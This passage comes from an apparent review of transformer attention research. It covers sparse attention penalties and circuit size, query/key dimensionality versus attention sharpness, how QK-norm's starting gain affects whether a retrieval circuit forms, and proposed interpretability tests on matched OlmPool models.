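| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, and the sparse OLMo model largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

This kind of sparsity is more extreme than entropy collapse. In a text of 64 tokens, a head with zero entropy still has 64 edges, one for each query. The heads of the sparse GPT-2 model averaged fewer than ten edges, so most queries in a typical head attended to nothing. Softmax alone does not allow this.

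Sparse attention of this kind can also remove nearly all the edges while the logits stay small. A gate with a dot product of −6 is open only 0.25% of the time. In a 64-dimensional head, that dot product gives an attention logit of −0.75, far smaller in magnitude than the logit gaps that nearly one-hot softmax attention needs.

Draye and colleagues measured the size of a circuit using pairs of prompts, one that leads to the correct answer and one altered to lead to a wrong one. They replaced the output of each head or edge with its output on the altered prompt, and ranked the heads and edges by how much this changed the model's preference for the correct answer. They then counted how many of the top-ranked components they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference.

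In a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The tasks included working out which of two people a sentence refers to and completing a Python function's documentation.

The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in edges. The penalty had already removed more than 99% of the edges in both models, so circuits with fewer edges were almost guaranteed. It did not directly penalise the number of heads, yet tasks also needed fewer heads.

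They also traced how GPT-2's features for "large" raised the score of "small" after the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads accounted for 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. Over ten such analyses, explaining 90% of the average connection between two features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Each analysis of the sparse model took minutes instead of hours.

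A smaller circuit isn't always easier to understand, and Draye and colleagues did not test whether people explained the sparse models more accurately. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. A head with one remaining edge could still read information that an earlier head had put at the position it attends to, as in the example with "a" and Zambia.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained model. But Draye and colleagues penalised edges while training a small four-layer model to add two-digit numbers. Its first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the next attended to the carry only when there was one. They leave open whether applying the penalty throughout a language model's pretraining would produce different circuits.

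These experiments don't test any of the stability remedies, and neither GPT-2 nor the first OLMo model used QK-norm. But if a few strong connections make a model easier to interpret, a remedy that spreads attention over many irrelevant tokens, as QK-norm seemed to do in Cohere's models, could make the model harder to interpret. Gates might avoid this problem, since QK-norm still allows dot products negative enough to close them, but the combination would need its own test.

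### Sharpness and the number of directions

A head that compares queries and keys along only a few directions should have a simpler mechanism, because there are fewer interactions to explain. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (September 2026), Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues studied how the number of directions relates to the sharpness of attention. They trained small language models, with four to eight million parameters, to predict text one character at a time. During training, the queries generally spread over more dimensions and the keys over fewer. Layers whose keys narrowed more also tended to develop sharper attention.

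The researchers tested whether the keys cause the sharpening by changing the weights during training in eight-layer models, with five random starts each. They measured the effective rank of the matrix of logits, which is roughly how many directions matter in it. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.

| Change during training | Attention entropy | Effective rank |
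|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 9.7 |
| Squeeze the keys into fewer dimensions | 2.08 | 6.0 |
| Freeze the key weights | 2.60 | 10.8 |
| Freeze the query weights | 2.55 | 9.4 |
| Start with equal query and key weights, then rotate the key weights once | 1.74 | 9.9 |

Squeezing the keys made attention sharper and reduced the number of directions, while freezing the key weights did the opposite. But the model in the last row has by far the sharpest attention, with about as many directions as the unchanged model. Freezing the query weights made attention broader without adding directions. So sharp attention doesn't always come with a simpler comparison between queries and keys, and we can't tell from entropy alone which models have simpler mechanisms.

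Gupta and colleagues did not test any of the remedies or try to explain what the heads do. The link between narrower keys, fewer directions and sharper attention appeared in four of six series of public checkpoints, so it may not hold for every language model.

### When the starting gain decides whether a circuit forms

Controlled comparisons of head roles, circuits or faithful explanations in models trained with and without one of the remedies are hard to find. The closest experiment, in *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026), varies the starting gain of QK-norm but never removes the normalisation.

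They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on artificial documents that assign a value to an item, repeat it several times and later replace it with a new value. The model has to give the latest value. To do this reliably, it needs a retrieval circuit that finds the right item and reads its latest value. It can also take a shortcut and copy the value at a fixed distance from the end, which is right only some of the time.

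The models used headwise QK-norm with heads of 64 entries. Gains that start at 1 limit the logits to 8 at first, and gains that start at 2 limit them to 32. Liao and Liang trained two models with each starting gain in two settings. The table gives the step by which the circuit had formed:

| Repetitions of the old value | Gain starts at 2 | Gain starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | Not within 16,000 steps |

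The two models that never formed the circuit reached 9% and 19% accuracy, while the models with a circuit were almost always right. The shortcut alone can reach about 14%.

Liao and Liang leave the cause open because two findings count against the obvious explanation, that a starting gain of 1 made the logits too small to pick out one token. In favor of that explanation, putting 90% of the weight on one of 224 tokens takes a gap of 7.6 when the other logits are equal, which is only just possible under a limit of 8 unless the other keys point away from the query. But the largest gains roughly doubled during training, even though the average fell, and by the end the failed models could have produced logits of up to 23 and 37. With 16 repetitions, the circuit also formed before the gains could have changed much. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a detail of QK-norm can determine whether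 a model forms a circuit to interpret.

In their main experiment, equally accurate models trained on the same kind of data learned to respond to repetition in opposite ways, so comparing single models can mislead. The experiment covered 25 data settings with three random starts each, and all 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate. The researchers then edited documents to swap how often the old and new values appeared, without changing the right answer. In one setting, the edit shifted one model towards the now-rarer value in 10% of documents, another in 48% and the third in 98%, though the three differed only in their random start.

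### A test on matched models

The OlmPool models that Bertsch and colleagues released could provide a direct comparison for QK-norm. The pool includes a Llama-style and an Olmo-style pair that place layer normalisation before each sub-layer and differ in whether they use QK-norm. Models with later normalisation diverged without QK-norm, so they can't serve as controls.

One test would be to measure circuit size in each pair, using the method of Draye and colleagues. The tasks should be simple and short enough for both models to do reliably, since OlmPool's retrieval-head scores were too low to be informative. If QK-norm spreads a task over more heads, circuits should be larger in the model that uses it. Edges to the first token should be counted separately, because a weaker attention sink could change the total without changing how the model solves the task.

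A second test would check the sum of feature contributions. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on both models in a pair, predict how much removing a feature would change each logit if all the lengths stayed fixed, and then remove the feature and let the lengths change. The average error would show how much accuracy is lost by treating the lengths as fixed. Ordinary models would also have some error because of the normalisation before attention, so researchers would need to compare the two models' errors.

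To test the attention map, researchers could hide one token at a time and check whether the tokens that receive the most attention have the largest effect on the output. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors would keep harmless attention sinks from dominating the result.

The main weakness is that two pairs of models can't show how much circuits vary between random starts, and the results of Liao and Liang suggest this variation can be large. Training smaller models from several starts would help, and some could use the other remedies. The learning rate would have to be low enough for ordinary attention to train stably but high enough for its logits to grow beyond the limits. If no logit ever reached the QK-Clip threshold, for example, the clipped model would be identical to the ordinary one.
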